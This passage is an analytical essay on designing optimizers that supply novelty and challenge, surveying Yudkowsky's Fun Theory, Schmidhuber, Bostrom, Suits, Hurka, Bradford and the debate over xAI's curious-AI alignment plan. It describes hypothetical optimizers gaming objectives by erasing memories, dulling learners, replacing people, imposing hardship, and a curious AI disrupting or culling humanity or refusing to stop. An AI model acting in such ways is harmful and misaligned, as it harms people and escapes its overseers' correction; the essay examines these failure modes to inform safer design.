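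Yudkowsky reaches a similar position without the mathematics. In *Complex Novelty* he writes that he could imagine carving one table leg if he could learn something non-obvious from it. In his Rubik's Cube example, a novice solving her first cube may discover parity and the idea of a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. A second scrambled cube can still be fun, but she has already learned those lessons. His earlier *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), a page he has since marked obsolete, adds that a better generalizer would see even a four-dimensional version of the puzzle as one it had already solved.

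Learnability passes the test for a constraint. It excludes the noisy television without a specific rule against it, and it follows from what makes novelty good, if Yudkowsky is right that new experiences are valuable because we learn from them.

Requiring new experiences to teach the person something of consequence would rule out random noise, but the requirement may be too strict. A first sight of snow seems worth having even if the person learns nothing of consequence from it. Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, allow for pleasures that involve no new information, such as hearing a familiar song in a different mood. The requirement can also exclude a good lesson by mistake. Schmidhuber notes that no general method finds the shortest program for a given string, so an optimizer can't always tell a deeply hidden pattern from noise. Both mistakes deprive the person of something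 good, but that is much less bad than a lifetime of noise.

### An endless supply of trivia

Something can be learnable without being worth learning. Yudkowsky imagines a person who has used up every deep insight, and then every shallow one, and whose remaining pleasure is discovering that 845 times 109 is 92,105. That fact is true, new to nearly everyone and easy to learn, and there are infinitely many like it.

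This particular fact brings less reward under Schmidhuber's formula than it seems to. A person who can multiply already has a short program that produces the answer, so learning the product doesn't shorten her description of it. He also offers a version that counts computing time, and under that one she might gain a little by remembering the result. The hidden-pattern string is a better source of trivia, because the optimizer can keep making new strings with unrelated rules and get about 900 bits of reward for each. Nobody can discover laws like gravity that quickly. The person would spend her life learning the rules of these strings, which would teach her nothing about anything else.

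The definition by Hughes and colleagues is stricter here. If the rules are unrelated, working out today's string doesn't help with tomorrow's, and the sequence fails for the same reason as the channel-hopping television. But trivia can build on earlier trivia. In the legal code of an invented kingdom, for example, each new statute might amend the old ones in increasingly intricate ways. Later statutes would be harder to foresee, but studying the earlier ones would help the reader predict them, so the code could satisfy both conditions until the reader's memory is full.

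Hughes and colleagues would say that interest depends on the observer's loss function, meaning her choice of which prediction errors count. Someone who doesn't care about the kingdom could give its statutes no weight. That would work, but then her judgment about what is worth knowing, not the statutes' learnability, would exclude them. She would also have to make that judgment before she knows anything about the system, because the definition requires her to fix the loss function first.

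### Would a measure of depth help?

One candidate is sophistication, a measure from the theory of computation. A string can be described in two parts, a set that contains it and its position within that set. The string's sophistication is the length of the shortest first part among the two-part descriptions that are about as short as its shortest description of any kind. It therefore measures the string's regularities and excludes its accidental details.

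For the coin flips, the set is "all strings of 1,000 bits", which takes very few bits to state, and the position within it takes 1,000. The set for the zeros also takes few bits to state. For the hidden pattern, the set is everything the rule can produce, so the rule takes 30 bits and the starting number takes 70. Sophistication is therefore close to zero for the coin flips and the zeros, and about 30 for the hidden pattern.

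The measure is more useful when applied to everything the person has seen. A thousand puzzles with unrelated rules are the typical output of one short recipe, which is to pick a random rule and a starting number, then apply the rule. That recipe describes the whole collection, so the collection's sophistication stays low however many puzzles it contains. An optimizer that had to raise sophistication couldn't do it by mass-producing puzzles.

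But the same reasoning applies to things people value. If simple physical laws and chance produced a rainforest, those laws are a short recipe and the rainforest is a typical output, so its sophistication is low too. No program can compute sophistication in general, either.

Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, use a more practical measure. They simulate cream mixing into coffee and define the cup's apparent complexity as the length of the shortest program for a blurred picture of it. Entropy rises throughout the mixing. In their simulations, apparent complexity rises and then falls if the particles interact, and they show that it never becomes large if the particles don't. This fits the intuition that a half-stirred cup is more interesting than separate layers or a uniform brown. But an optimizer that maximized apparent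 complexity could keep giving a person half-stirred cups with different swirls, even though she would know how cream mixes after the first few.

Yudkowsky's own account of depth is more promising. He calls an insight deep if it makes many future problems easier. A designer could test for this by checking whether a lesson helps the person with problems the optimizer didn't make. The statutes of the invented kingdom would fail this test, while parity, learned from a Rubik's Cube, would pass because it helps in other parts of mathematics. But the test would exclude many harmless enthusiasms, such as the genealogies in a favourite fantasy novel. A powerful optimizer might also pass it by changing the world instead of the lesson, for example by making everyone's daily business depend on the kingdom's laws.

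### Do deep insights run out?

If there are only finitely many deep insights, even an optimizer with a good measure of depth would eventually run out of them and be left with trivia. Yudkowsky thinks the supply is probably endless. Any list of known deep insights will be finite, he argues, but that doesn't justify concluding that no others exist. Learning uses up problems but also opens new ones, since it is easier to invent group theory after solving the Rubik's Cube.

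Yudkowsky's most mathematical argument concerns Turing machines, which are idealized computers with a fixed number of internal states. The "busy beaver" for a given number of states is the machine that runs longest on a blank tape before halting. The four-state champion runs for 107 steps and the five-state champion for 47,176,870. No program can compute these numbers for every size, because it could then be used to tell whether any given machine ever halts, which no program can do. He takes this to suggest that larger machines keep showing new kinds of behaviour, which an observer with unlimited time could learn but not reduce to earlier kinds. He calls the argument suggestive but not conclusive.

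Even an endless supply of novelty may not include anything a person would want. Yudkowsky anticipates a reader who wouldn't be thrilled to study slightly larger Turing machines until the end of time, and answers that novelty is only one dimension of fun. A commenter on *Complex Novelty* couldn't see why solving yet another irrelevant mathematical problem was any better than turning another table leg. Ziesche and Yampolskiy argue that there is infinitely much to know, but say they cannot prove that infinitely much of it would be fun for anyone.

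The total supply of deep insights hardly matters for one person with an ordinary lifespan, since she will die without reading most of existing mathematics. An optimizer that counts only how much she learns would give her trivia long before those insights ran out, because trivia is easier to produce.

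## What empty kinds of novelty remain once noise is excluded?

Suppose designers require every experience to be new to a person and to leave her better at predicting or handling something. This stops an optimizer from filling her days with static, but the optimizer can still meet the requirement while teaching her even less than trivia would. Whether an experience qualifies depends on what she remembers, how quickly she learns, who counts as "the person", and which differences count as new, and an optimizer could exploit each of these.

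### Old lessons for an altered learner

The simplest trick is to erase memories. On Monday a woman works out why some arrangements of a Rubik's Cube are impossible, and she is delighted. On Sunday night the optimizer deletes the memory, and the next day she works it out again. Her discovery meets the requirement every Monday, because "new to her" refers only to what she remembers at the time.

Schmidhuber's measure of compression progress can rule out rewards for making a person forget a rule and relearn it, but only if she still remembers the data the rule describes. Suppose she earns 900 bits for finding the rule behind a 1,000-bit string. If the optimizer then deletes the rule from her mind and designers apply the same formula to the deletion, the description grows back to 1,000 bits and the reward is −900, so the cycle earns nothing. But the formula compares two descriptions of the same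 history, so it registers no loss if the optimizer also deletes her memory of the string. Designers could prevent this by keeping a record of her experiences that the optimizer can't edit, and scoring her against it. The definition of open-endedness by Hughes and colleagues is stricter, because it requires her errors to keep falling as she sees more, and a memory wipe makes them rise.

The optimizer could also leave her memories alone and make her worse at generalizing, as Yudkowsky jokingly proposed for Peer and his table legs. For example, there are 81 products of two digits from 1 to 9, but a child who notices that the order doesn't matter has only 45 to learn. If the optimizer removed that insight, she would have 36 more to learn. She would also have to learn every larger product separately if it removed her grasp of long multiplication.

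Dulling her ability to learn is a poor strategy if the objective counts bits, because someone who generalizes badly shortens her description of the world less. It works much better if the objective counts the days on which she learns something, a natural choice for designers who don't want all her novelty to arrive in one week. A supply of 1,000 lessons lasts 100 days if she learns ten a day, but nearly three years if she learns one a day. The definition by Hughes and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because it takes the observer as given, and a dulled observer's errors still fall, only more slowly.

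Designers could measure newness against the abilities a person would have had without interference. This standard follows if new experiences are valuable because they leave the person understanding more. But somebody would have to estimate how the person would have developed, and education also interferes with their abilities.

### Fresh people instead of experienced ones

An optimizer that serves many people can keep novelty high by replacing them with new people. Suppose there is room for a fixed number of people and the objective is the total number of lessons they learn. The figures in this table are invented, but they follow a plausible pattern in which learning starts slowly, peaks in youth and then goes through a long decline.

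| Decade of life | Lessons in that decade | Average per decade if life ends there |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 40 | 40 |
| 2nd | 100 | 70 |
| 3rd | 85 | 75 |
| 4th | 55 | 70 |
| 5th | 35 | 63 |
| 6th | 25 | 57 |

The average is highest if each life ends at thirty, so the optimizer does best by replacing people at that age. Foresters who want the most timber from a plot over the long run follow the same rule, felling the trees once their growth in a year drops to their average yearly growth so far. The optimizer could do this without killing anyone directly, by neglecting the diseases of middle age and encouraging large families.

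Replacing people with newborns exploits an objective that adds up lessons regardless of who learns them. Utilitarian theories that add up well-being across people have long faced a similar objection, that they seem to treat people as replaceable. A ban on killing would only add to a list of prohibitions, and the optimizer could get around it by neglecting people. A better constraint would treat a lesson as good for the person who learns it, so that a newborn's lessons do nothing for someone who died to make room. Designers could score each existing life separately and refuse to offset a loss in one with a gain in another. Some philosophers would reject this constraint because they think creating a good life is a benefit that can outweigh other losses.

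Erasing a person's memory is also hard to distinguish from replacing the person. On theories that tie personal identity to memory, a woman who lost all her memories would not survive, even if her body did.

### Recolored pixels

The last trick leaves people as they are and varies only surface details. In his Fun Theory essay in praise of boredom, Yudkowsky gives the example of replaying one level of *Super Mario Brothers* with slightly different pixel colors each time, which is still doing the same thing again. Such changes could pass a learning requirement if the colors followed a rule that the player could gradually work out, because each version would be new and she would get better at predicting the next. The optimizer can do this because the requirement doesn't specify which differences matter.

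Yudkowsky had argued in *Complex Novelty* that an activity is old, and therefore boring, if it teaches a person no insight she didn't already have. In the later essay he notices that this condemns too much. Breathing teaches nobody anything, yet nobody would want to get bored with it. He exempts two sorts of repetition:

- Some activities are so low-level, with so few possible variations, that a person couldn't avoid repeating them, and other things depend on them. Breathing and cell division are examples.
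- Others are so high-level that keeping them fixed still leaves an immense range of particular possibilities, and they are bound up with a person's identity or values. Thinking is an example.

Yudkowsky illustrates the second with a conscious chess program that can't see its own workings. Every game looks different to it, and it is content. Then it becomes able to watch its own code run, and sees that it calls the same position evaluator and the same sorting routine on every move. Yudkowsky has a small fear that understanding intelligence completely would do this to him, so that every new problem would be just another occasion for being intelligent. He doesn't expect this to happen. Someone who got bored with changing her beliefs in response to evidence, and decided to believe whatever she read on an anonymous message board, would be making a terrible mistake. He concludes that people should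 look for novelty at the levels in between.

### Can anyone say what a middle level is?

Without some way to pick out the middle level, a designer would have to list the things that may repeat. Some of Yudkowsky's commenters wanted a single exemption for anything a person does as a means to something else. Jumping in a Mario game stays tolerable through thousands of repetitions because the player jumps to get somewhere, and the same goes for breathing and thinking. But this exemption is too broad. A worker on an assembly line repeats one movement to earn her wages, and it bores her. An optimizer could also make any repetition qualify by giving it a goal.

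The commenter who gave the Mario example also suggested that people might get bored only with what they do consciously. Yudkowsky wonders whether a mind should perceive its most stable processes at all. But an optimizer allowed to hide repetition from people could hide much of it.

Designers might do better with a test of transfer, which counts two activities as the same if skill at one is enough for the other. A player who has beaten the original Mario level can immediately beat a recolored version, so that version isn't new, even if she learns something about the colors. *Persuasion* does count as new to someone who has finished *Emma*, because she still has to read it. The test doesn't need a list of repetitions, so it would apply even to those nobody had thought of. It works only if the optimizer can't edit the learner, because a sufficiently dulled player would have to learn the recolored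 level from the start.

The transfer test identifies repetition, but not which repetitions are fine. Breathing fails it, and so does dinner with an old friend if neither person learns anything. Yudkowsky's low-level exemption could perhaps be defined by counting possibilities and checking what depends on the activity. His high-level exemption can't be defined this way, because it refers to a person's identity and values, and two people can differ in which repeated activities are part of who they are. A designer could instead list those activities, ask the person, or use a model trained on human judgments of what is interesting.

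### People who are content with repetition

The economist Robin Hanson asked in the comments whether Yudkowsky had described the human concept of boredom or only his own. He wrote that plenty of people are happy to keep winning by the same approach year after year. When they do want something new, such as a car every year or a promotion every two years, they want it as a sign of status and don't expect to learn from it.

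One reply to Hanson was that the lives he had in mind look uniform only when described coarsely, since those people don't watch the same film each time they go to the cinema or eat the same food every day. Another was that most of them would find a life anywhere near as repetitive as a single video game level unbearable.

Those replies are persuasive about total repetition but weaker against a commenter who pointed out that some people play *Mario Kart* thousands of times and enjoy it, while others always need the newest *Final Fantasy*. Someone answered that devoted players notice finer details each time, as he did when he rewatched *King Kong*. But as another commenter observed, if rewatching a film counts as novelty, the word means something far from its ordinary sense. The commenter who raised *Mario Kart* also asked whether it was fair for people who need ever more complex fun to use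 far more of the available energy than people who are happy with bowling.

People in the exchange had only examples, not survey data, but the examples make it hard to believe that everyone needs the same amount of novelty. A fixed quota would harm some people. For example, an optimizer that enforced one would keep taking bowling away from someone who likes it. A constraint against supplying fake novelty avoids this problem, because it doesn't require the optimizer to supply any novelty.

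### Would any capable agent get bored?

Some people think designers can leave boredom out because any competent agent will develop it. A LessWrong commenter argued that getting stuck on one activity is a common way to fail at almost any goal, so many kinds of goal-directed systems will learn to avoid it. The commenter thought evolution gave people boredom for that reason, and that a gold-mining machine would likewise get bored with unprofitable research but not with digging holes.

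Yudkowsky argues that efficient exploration ends in repetition. An agent with 1,000 plays on ten slot machines, each with its own fixed payout, should try each machine once and use the other 990 plays on the best. With a million plays, the same strategy puts it on the best machine 99.999% of the time. If the payouts vary at random, the agent has to sample for longer, but under good strategies the share of plays on inferior machines keeps shrinking. Yudkowsky expects a machine that maximizes paperclips to behave this way, searching hard for better methods early on and then, as the search yields less, making more and more paperclips by the best method it has found. Humans began exploring because it was useful but now value a steady supply of novelty for its own sake, and he sees no reason for other agents to share that value.

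The commenter is right that some exploration would continue, because the real world changes, unlike the slot machines, and an agent in it has to keep checking for something better. But a powerful optimizer can also make its surroundings more predictable, which reduces the need to check. The two sides also disagree less than they seem to, since the agent in the commenter's example never tires of digging. Boredom that serves a goal leads an agent to vary its methods when they stop working, but gives it no reason to want people's lives to be varied.

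Yudkowsky also imagines aliens who count more things as the same than we do. They might look at one day in one person's life and never bother to look at the rest of us.

### Would a curious AI keep people around?

Elon Musk has relied on the opposite expectation. When he founded the AI company xAI in 2023, he said that an AI interested in the universe would be unlikely to wipe out an interesting part of it, just as humans respect chimpanzees and would not exterminate them (The Decoder, *Elon Musk's xAI aims to find out*, 2023). That July, he said that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity", and that all the planets, moons and asteroids combined were probably less interesting (Fortune, 2023). He preferred giving an AI this interest to programming it with morality, because programmers would have to decide whose morality to use, and because he feared that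 a small change could flip a trained moral goal into its opposite.

In Musk's plan, the AI gets novelty from studying people. The blogger Scott Alexander (2023), in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, replied that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but the flies rarely fare well. An AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, and keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. After learning what it could from human flourishing, it might move on, as researchers did after building colonies of contented rats. It might replace people with intelligent lizards once humans had become familiar after a thousand years, or dissect a few thousand people and simulate the rest using few resources.

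Musk could answer that simulations that take little computation would lose what makes people interesting. Some processes are so complicated that nobody can learn their outcome without running something equally complicated, and a civilization may be one of them. That is a fair reply to one of Alexander's cases, but it gives the AI a reason only to keep some people in existence, possibly far fewer than eight billion, and no reason to treat them well. The comparison with chimpanzees isn't reassuring either, since chimpanzees are endangered and laboratories experimented on them for decades.

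Alexander also doubts that anyone could build the AI that Musk describes. Developers reward behavior that looks curious, but many different goals produce that behavior. An AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system would explore jungles and icy moons during training. Later it might empty the solar system so that it could be certain of knowing everything there. An AI curious only about things that already exist might forbid people to have children, because new lives would complicate what it was studying. He suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity can be satisfied better by something dull, most obviously random noise, than by humans. A learnability condition would exclude the noise but not the other cases. He adds that an AI trained to follow orders could be told to be curious and later told to stop, but one trained only to be curious might not stop.

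The forum post *Maximal curiousity is not useful* argues that human curiosity is about as hard to write down as human values, because which truths interest people depends on what they care about. A child who loves dinosaurs may be bored by history, and most people would rather hear gossip about a friend than learn how many valence electrons carbon has. Even an AI that copied human curiosity perfectly might leave poverty and disease in place to see how people cope, since people are drawn to stories of conflict.

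Musk has kept the idea but claims less for it. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that by July 2025 he thought AI would "most likely" be good for humanity, and wanted to be there to see it even if it turned out not to be. In an early 2026 interview, he said that people would not control something vastly more intelligent than themselves, though they could try to give it the right values. Discussing the interview in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls Musk's ideas about alignment confused and reports that xAI's former safety team has left. Musk responded that safety is everyone's job there.

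In an October 2026 conversation, Elon Musk again named truth-seeking and curiosity as the principles to build into AI, and joked, "I hope AI is nice to us" (Hindustan Times, *Elon Musk says 'people will find ways to be happy'*). According to Huxiu's edited Chinese version, *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he argued that a curious system would value human civilization as a rich sample, worth more to it than a dead universe. He added that if the world is a simulation, its operators would shut down stagnant simulations first, so avoiding dullness helps a civilization survive.

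If people are safe because a curious AI finds them interesting, a peaceful, settled society is in more danger than a turbulent one. If the society it was studying grew quiet, the AI would have a reason to disrupt it.

### Does interestingness run out?

Bostrom (2024) observes in *Deep Utopia* that interesting times are often horrible for the people who live through them. He considers making the universe more interesting as one source of meaning for people with no practical problems left (*A Solved World*, Arena Magazine).

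Bostrom distinguishes the feeling of interest from objective interestingness, which is whether something deserves that interest. Advanced neurotechnology could abolish the feeling of boredom, so a person might be enthralled forever by something dull. Objective interestingness is harder to supply. Bostrom expects it to peak around the arrival of machine superintelligence, stay extraordinarily high for perhaps a decade, and then sink below the level of even fairly stagnant periods of history, because the most important discoveries would already have been made.

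The number of possible combinations of ideas overstates how much worthwhile novelty remains. Ten ideas make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so the supply grows much faster than anyone uses it up, but most pairs join unrelated ideas, and the count includes the recolored levels along with the good ones. Bostrom allows that people who find meaning in representing the world's changing patterns might never run out of material, but he worries that other minds would find the patterns far more efficiently, leaving people to read the results.

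That matters less if interest is relative to the person, since group theory is new to every student even though mathematicians have known it for two centuries. But Bostrom thinks that fairly soon in a very long life, each further year would add less interest than the one before. An optimizer that counted interesting years would then have the same reason as before to replace the old with the young.

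## When is difficulty good for a person, and when is it only suffering?

Challenge is a stranger thing to want than novelty, because people work so hard to get rid of it. In his Fun Theory essay on challenge, Yudkowsky imagines a future where machines do everything and people play computer games to keep from getting bored. The games still take effort, so programmers write software that takes over whenever a player gets stuck. It would be simpler to make the games easy in the first place, so progress ends with people staring at a screen that reads "YOU WIN". One commenter recommended *Progress Quest*, a real role-playing game that plays itself while its owner watches.

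Yudkowsky concludes that a very long life needs activities that are good to do as well as good to have finished. In a race, he cares that the other runners are real, that nobody has arranged the result, and that the winner ran with her own legs and willpower instead of pressing a button. He doesn't apply this to every goal. Suppose a researcher has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer, learning new skills and making friends along the way, and a superintelligent alien then offers her one for thirty dollars. Yudkowsky thinks she should take it, because a single patient's suffering outweighs any fun she could have solving the problem herself.

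An optimizer told to maximize challenge would have reason to turn the alien away. To prevent this, designers need to know why the difficulty of a race is worth keeping when the difficulty of curing cancer isn't.

### Unnecessary obstacles

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits briefly defines playing a game as a "voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His full definition has three parts.

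The player needs a goal that someone could describe and reach without the game, such as getting a ball into a hole or standing on top of a mountain. Suits calls this the prelusory goal, from the Latin for "game". The game also needs constitutive rules, which forbid the most efficient ways of reaching the goal. A golfer may not carry the ball to the hole, and a climber may not take a helicopter. The Marginalian (2026) quotes Suits's remark that what would be irrational anywhere else seems essential in games. One of Yudkowsky's commenters similarly observed that an extraordinarily efficient method is an invention in the real world but cheating in a game.

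The last part is the lusory attitude, which means the player accepts the rules because they make the activity possible. In his half of *Games and the Good* (2006), a pair of papers, the other by John Tasioulas, the philosopher Thomas Hurka explains why the definition needs this part. A farmer who can't afford a mechanical harvester brings in his crop by hand. The work is hard, and he is pursuing a goal by inefficient means. But he isn't playing a game, because he would much rather have the machine.

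Suits's condition is easier to meet than it looks. A professional golfer who cares only about money still accepts the rules, because he must play golf to get paid, and Hurka thinks it would be absurd to deny that he is playing. To describe play that is good in itself, Hurka uses Hastings Rashdall's older formula, in which players accept the obstacles because they are difficult. Most people who play games have at least some of this amateur attitude. Near the end of a World Series game that his team lost, even Pete Rose, a baseball player many disliked for how much he would do to win, told an opposing coach that it was the greatest game ever played, win or lose.

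### Why difficulty might be good in itself

Hurka gives two reasons for thinking that difficulty is good. First, building a successful business is an achievement and tying a shoelace usually isn't, mainly because building a business is harder. Second, he draws on Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would stimulate a person's brain to give her the pleasure of climbing Everest without the climb. He argues that a life on the machine falls short largely because she has false beliefs about her surroundings and never reaches any of her goals. He concludes that achievement, like knowledge, is good as a connection to reality.

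In Hurka's simple model of which achievements are best, every goal a person achieves is worth one unit, plus one more for each other goal she achieved as a means to it. Seven unrelated goals are then worth 7 units. If the seven form a pyramid, with four small goals serving two larger ones that serve a single goal at the top, the total is 4 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 7 = 17. A pyramid is also harder to complete, because there are more places to fail, so the same structure makes a project both difficult and good. The model fits chess and most of golf, but Hurka admits that it doesn't explain the value of brute strength, or why people admire weightlifting more than pie-eating contests.

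He calls the model artificial, but an optimizer would take it literally. Suppose the pyramid is someone's plan to open a café, and the optimizer invents two permits that she must obtain before each of her four smallest goals. She now has fifteen goals to achieve, and her café is worth 49 units instead of 17. (Hurka would deny much value to repeating the same type of task, so each permit would have to be annoying in its own way.)

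Gwen Bradford gives effort a larger role. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), a post about her book *Achievement* (2015), she asks why people sacrifice so much to run a marathon, write a novel or bake a perfect soufflé. The philosopher Hasko von Kriegstein explains her view in *Review of Gwen Bradford* (2016). An achievement is a difficult activity that competently causes some product, and an activity is difficult for someone if it takes enough intense effort from her. Tying shoes, for example, is difficult for a recent amputee. Complexity often demands effort, but an activity can be complex and easy, like talking in one's native language, or simple and hard, like holding a heavy rock overhead. Bradford thinks that people flourish by exercising their central capacities, including the will. Difficult activity exercises the will, competent activity exercises reason, and an achievement gains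 further value by uniting the two.

Someone might object that climbing is good whether or not it is hard. According to Philosophical Disquisitions' *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (2017), Bradford replies by asking why it is good. She thinks the most plausible answer is that climbing is difficult and involves triumph over adversity, which leads back to her own view.

### If difficulty is good, why not add more?

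*Do Great Video Games Require Suffering?* (Boyd, 2026) retells one of Bradford's examples, in which two writers produce equally good novels. Smith has the usual mixture of frustrating and productive days. Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog, struggles with his mental health, and finds the writing agonizing. Bradford holds that Jones has achieved more. But then an optimizer that maximizes achievement could make Smith's novel a greater achievement by taking away his wife, his house and his dog. More generally, if difficulty adds value, hampering people seems to add value too.

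A defender of Bradford can say that achievement is only one good among several, so Jones is much worse off overall even if his novel is the greater achievement. That seems right about Jones, and it explains why Smith's friends shouldn't burn his house down, but it doesn't help with an optimizer whose objective contains only achievement. The defender might add that an achievement needs a product, and a novelist in enough misery never finishes. This limits the hardship, but the optimizer would still aim for the most misery in which Jones can write. Critics also raise the related problem of absurdly difficult tasks. Wongsamut (2025) defends Bradford against this objection in *Revisiting Gwen Bradford's Account of Valuable Achievements*.

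Perhaps only some effort counts towards achievement. In *Effort and Achievement* (2017), von Kriegstein distinguishes absolute effort, the amount of physical and mental resources someone puts into a task, from percentage effort, the share of her available resources that she puts in. He compares a billionaire whose $31 million in political donations is 1% of his wealth with a man whose $2,500 donation is half of everything he has. Von Kriegstein thinks percentage effort matters more to achievement. It explains why swimming 1,000 metres is a greater achievement for a third-grader than for Michael Phelps, since the child has to use a larger share of her resources.

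But an optimizer could also bring a person closer to her limit by lowering it. If she has 100 units of effort available, a walk that takes 30 uses 30% of them. If the optimizer first wears her down until she has only 40, the same walk uses 75%. Shortening her life would have a similar effect, because von Kriegstein measures her available resources from the day she adopts a goal to the last moment at which she could reach it, which for an open-ended goal is her death. Suppose she can give 5,000 hours of full effort a year and at twenty takes up an open-ended goal that needs 10,000. If she lives to eighty, she will have used about 3% of her resources on it, but if she dies at thirty, she will have used 20%. Von Kriegstein accepts that someone who dies at thirty has in one sense achieved more than someone who reached the same goal and lived decades longer. That is a reasonable thing to say at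 a funeral, but an optimizer with this measure in its objective would have a reason to kill people once they succeed.

Von Kriegstein excludes wasted effort, meaning effort that the person believes makes no difference to her chances of success. This stops the optimizer from raising the score with busywork that she recognizes as useless, but it doesn't exclude effort spent on obstacles that really are in her way. If the optimizer bolts her office door every morning, she rightly believes that she must get it open before she can work, so that effort still counts.

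Another of his examples comes close to deliberate hampering. Liz, who doesn't enjoy math, has to keep her mind off a novel she is reading while she takes a 15-minute test. Resisting that temptation is an extra mental task, so she makes more effort than an equally gifted classmate who loves math. He then imagines a cruel experimenter who shows Liz her favourite candy bar every three minutes, and concludes that as far as effort goes, it doesn't matter whether the temptation comes from her own mind or from outside. If so, the experimenter has made her result more of an achievement, but it is hard to believe that he has made her better off.

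Other accounts of difficulty avoid this problem but have problems of their own. Von Kriegstein himself argues in *On Being Difficult* (2019) that difficulty can't consist only of intense effort. The philosopher Ian Dunkle measures difficulty by how hard other people would have to work to compete, not how hard the achiever worked. He can therefore say that Phelps's Olympic medals were great achievements even if they came easily. On Dunkle's measure, weakening Phelps would no longer raise his score, but weakening all the other swimmers would.

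In *Not Always Worth the Effort*, Hirji (2019) objects that Bradford focuses too narrowly on the will, and proposes that achievements fully exercise any of a range of human capacities. On that view, a hardship that leaves someone too exhausted to think clearly could make her work less of an achievement. This standard seems closer to what people admire, but an optimizer could still impose any hardship that called for ingenuity as well as endurance, such as being lost in a desert.

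### Does suffering build character?

In *Evil and the God of Love* (1966), John Hick gave a well-known defence of manufactured hardship. He argued that God put people in a world of real danger and difficulty so that they could become good through their own choices. On his view, nobody can learn courage where nothing is dangerous, or compassion where nobody suffers. The standard reply to this "soul-making" theodicy is that suffering often fails to improve people. It embitters or breaks many of them, and a baby who dies of an infection has no time to learn anything. Hick admitted that much suffering does no visible good in this life. He relied on an afterlife in which people go on developing, which the designers of an optimizer can't do.

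*Games and the Good* makes a less religious version of the argument. Suits imagined a utopia where machines meet every need and people spend their time on games. Hurka thinks this utopia would lack one kind of good, because a doctor there could perform every step of a treatment, but pushing a button would have cured the patient too. He considers saving a real patient a better achievement than winning an equally hard game. An optimizer could use this as a reason to keep diseases going, but Hurka holds that a utopia without illness can be better on balance than any world in which doctors have something useful to do.

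Many people who have lived through a trauma say that it made them stronger or closer to others. In 2009 the psychologist Patricia Frazier and her colleagues tested whether such reports are accurate. They surveyed university students twice, some weeks apart, and focused on those who had gone through a traumatic event in between. They then compared how much these students thought they had grown with how much their answers had changed on things such as relationships and meaning in life. The two were generally unrelated. Distress tended to rise among students who believed they had grown and fall among those whose answers had improved.

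A few weeks is a short time for character to change, so this doesn't show that growth after trauma never happens. In a later meta-analysis, Judith Mangelsdorf and colleagues (2019) pooled studies that followed people over time. They found gains in self-esteem and relationships after both happy and terrible events. In most studies with a comparison group, people who hadn't had the event changed about as much. They found no general evidence that bad events do more for people than good ones.

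These results undermine the case for deliberately imposing hardship, even if the only aim is to build character. An optimizer that measured character by asking survivors how much they had grown might be rewarded for distressing them.

### Stories need pain, but lives might not

Fiction offers more tempting arguments for suffering. In *Serious Stories* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky notes that writing manuals tell authors to hurt their characters and end every scene in disaster, and that nearly all the stories people call great are tragic. A story in which everything goes right, where the villain apologizes before the final battle and becomes a friend, is painful to read. Yudkowsky asks whether a life in which everything went right would be just as bad.

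His first answer is that stories and lives succeed by different standards. Most people go a long time without facing an assassination attempt, and their lives don't seem emptier for it. He also suggests that stories need striving, and that pain is only the usual way to supply it. He thinks somebody could test this but doesn't say how.

Yudkowsky's other explanation for why great stories are sad is that pain is much easier to produce than pleasure. A novice can cause agony in seconds with one kick, while an equally intense pleasure would take an expert hours to produce, if anyone can produce it at all. Authors have to exaggerate to reach a reader through text, and perhaps they can't make happiness intense enough. If this explanation is right, we can learn little about how to live from the sadness of great stories. It also suggests that an optimizer would cause pain if designers measured challenge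 by the intensity of a person's experience, since that would be the easiest way to raise it.

The philosopher David Pearce wants to abolish suffering and motivate people with differing degrees of bliss. Yudkowsky thinks this is probably feasible but is drawn to a less drastic change, a world with "broken legs, or even broken hearts, but no broken people". People would still feel the pain that keeps a finger out of the fire, and perhaps the pain of losing a lover. They would no longer face starvation, or the daily weariness that wears some down until they think of suicide. They might also be stronger, so that the remaining pain frightened them less. He isn't sure, and admits that he may only be afraid of a very different world, and that a child who grew up without AIDS or cancer might want to abolish heartbreak next.

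His distinction depends on what pain does to a person, not on how much it hurts. This is useful to designers because a short, severe pain can leave someone unharmed, while years of minor misery can break her. But a rule against breaking people isn't enough, because an optimizer that maximized hardship under that rule would take everyone as close to breaking as it could.

### What makes hardship welcome

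Some people choose hardship they could easily avoid. *Elden Ring*, a video game in which players die repeatedly to the same enemies, had sold 30 million copies by April 2025, as Fan reports in *Why Do We Suffer for Fun?* (2026). He argues that games like this are enjoyable when the difficulty is fair and learnable, which means that enemies signal their attacks, the rules stay consistent, and players learn something from each death. *Lords of the Fallen* (2014) borrowed much of the same design but had a mixed reception, and some reviewers complained that blows didn't register reliably. Players are in no physical danger when their characters die, and Fan cites psychologists who found that people can enjoy unpleasant experiences if they feel safe and in control.

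Fan bases this mainly on his own reading of four games and on other people's research, so it is better at suggesting causes than at proving them. In one study he relies on, 95 players of *Dark Souls III* linked their experiences of achievement overwhelmingly to difficulty and failure, yet rated those experiences as very enjoyable. He warns that such players are the ones who kept playing. Only a minority of the people who start the game on Steam finish it, and many who found it merely unpleasant will have quit.

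Juul (2009), in *Fear of Failing?*, had 85 people play a short game in which they steered a growing snake past its enemies, then asked them to rate it. Players who lost some lives but finished rated the game higher than both those who never finished and those who finished without losing a life. This result is only suggestive, because a pattern at least this strong would turn up by chance about 6% of the time if performance made no difference. There was stronger evidence that players who said they had failed because of their own mistake liked the game more than players who said it was too hard (p < 0.016).

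This might mean that people enjoy failing when they feel responsible for it. But someone who already likes a game may be more willing to take the blame, and nearly all of Juul's players were keen gamers, most of them men. When he asked how they could tell a game was too easy, 27% said in various ways that they didn't have to rethink their strategy, while only 6% mentioned never failing. Juul concludes that failure makes a game more interesting because it forces players to try something new. Repeating a section they have already mastered doesn't make it more interesting, and he suspects that casual games are popular partly because they rarely require players to do so.

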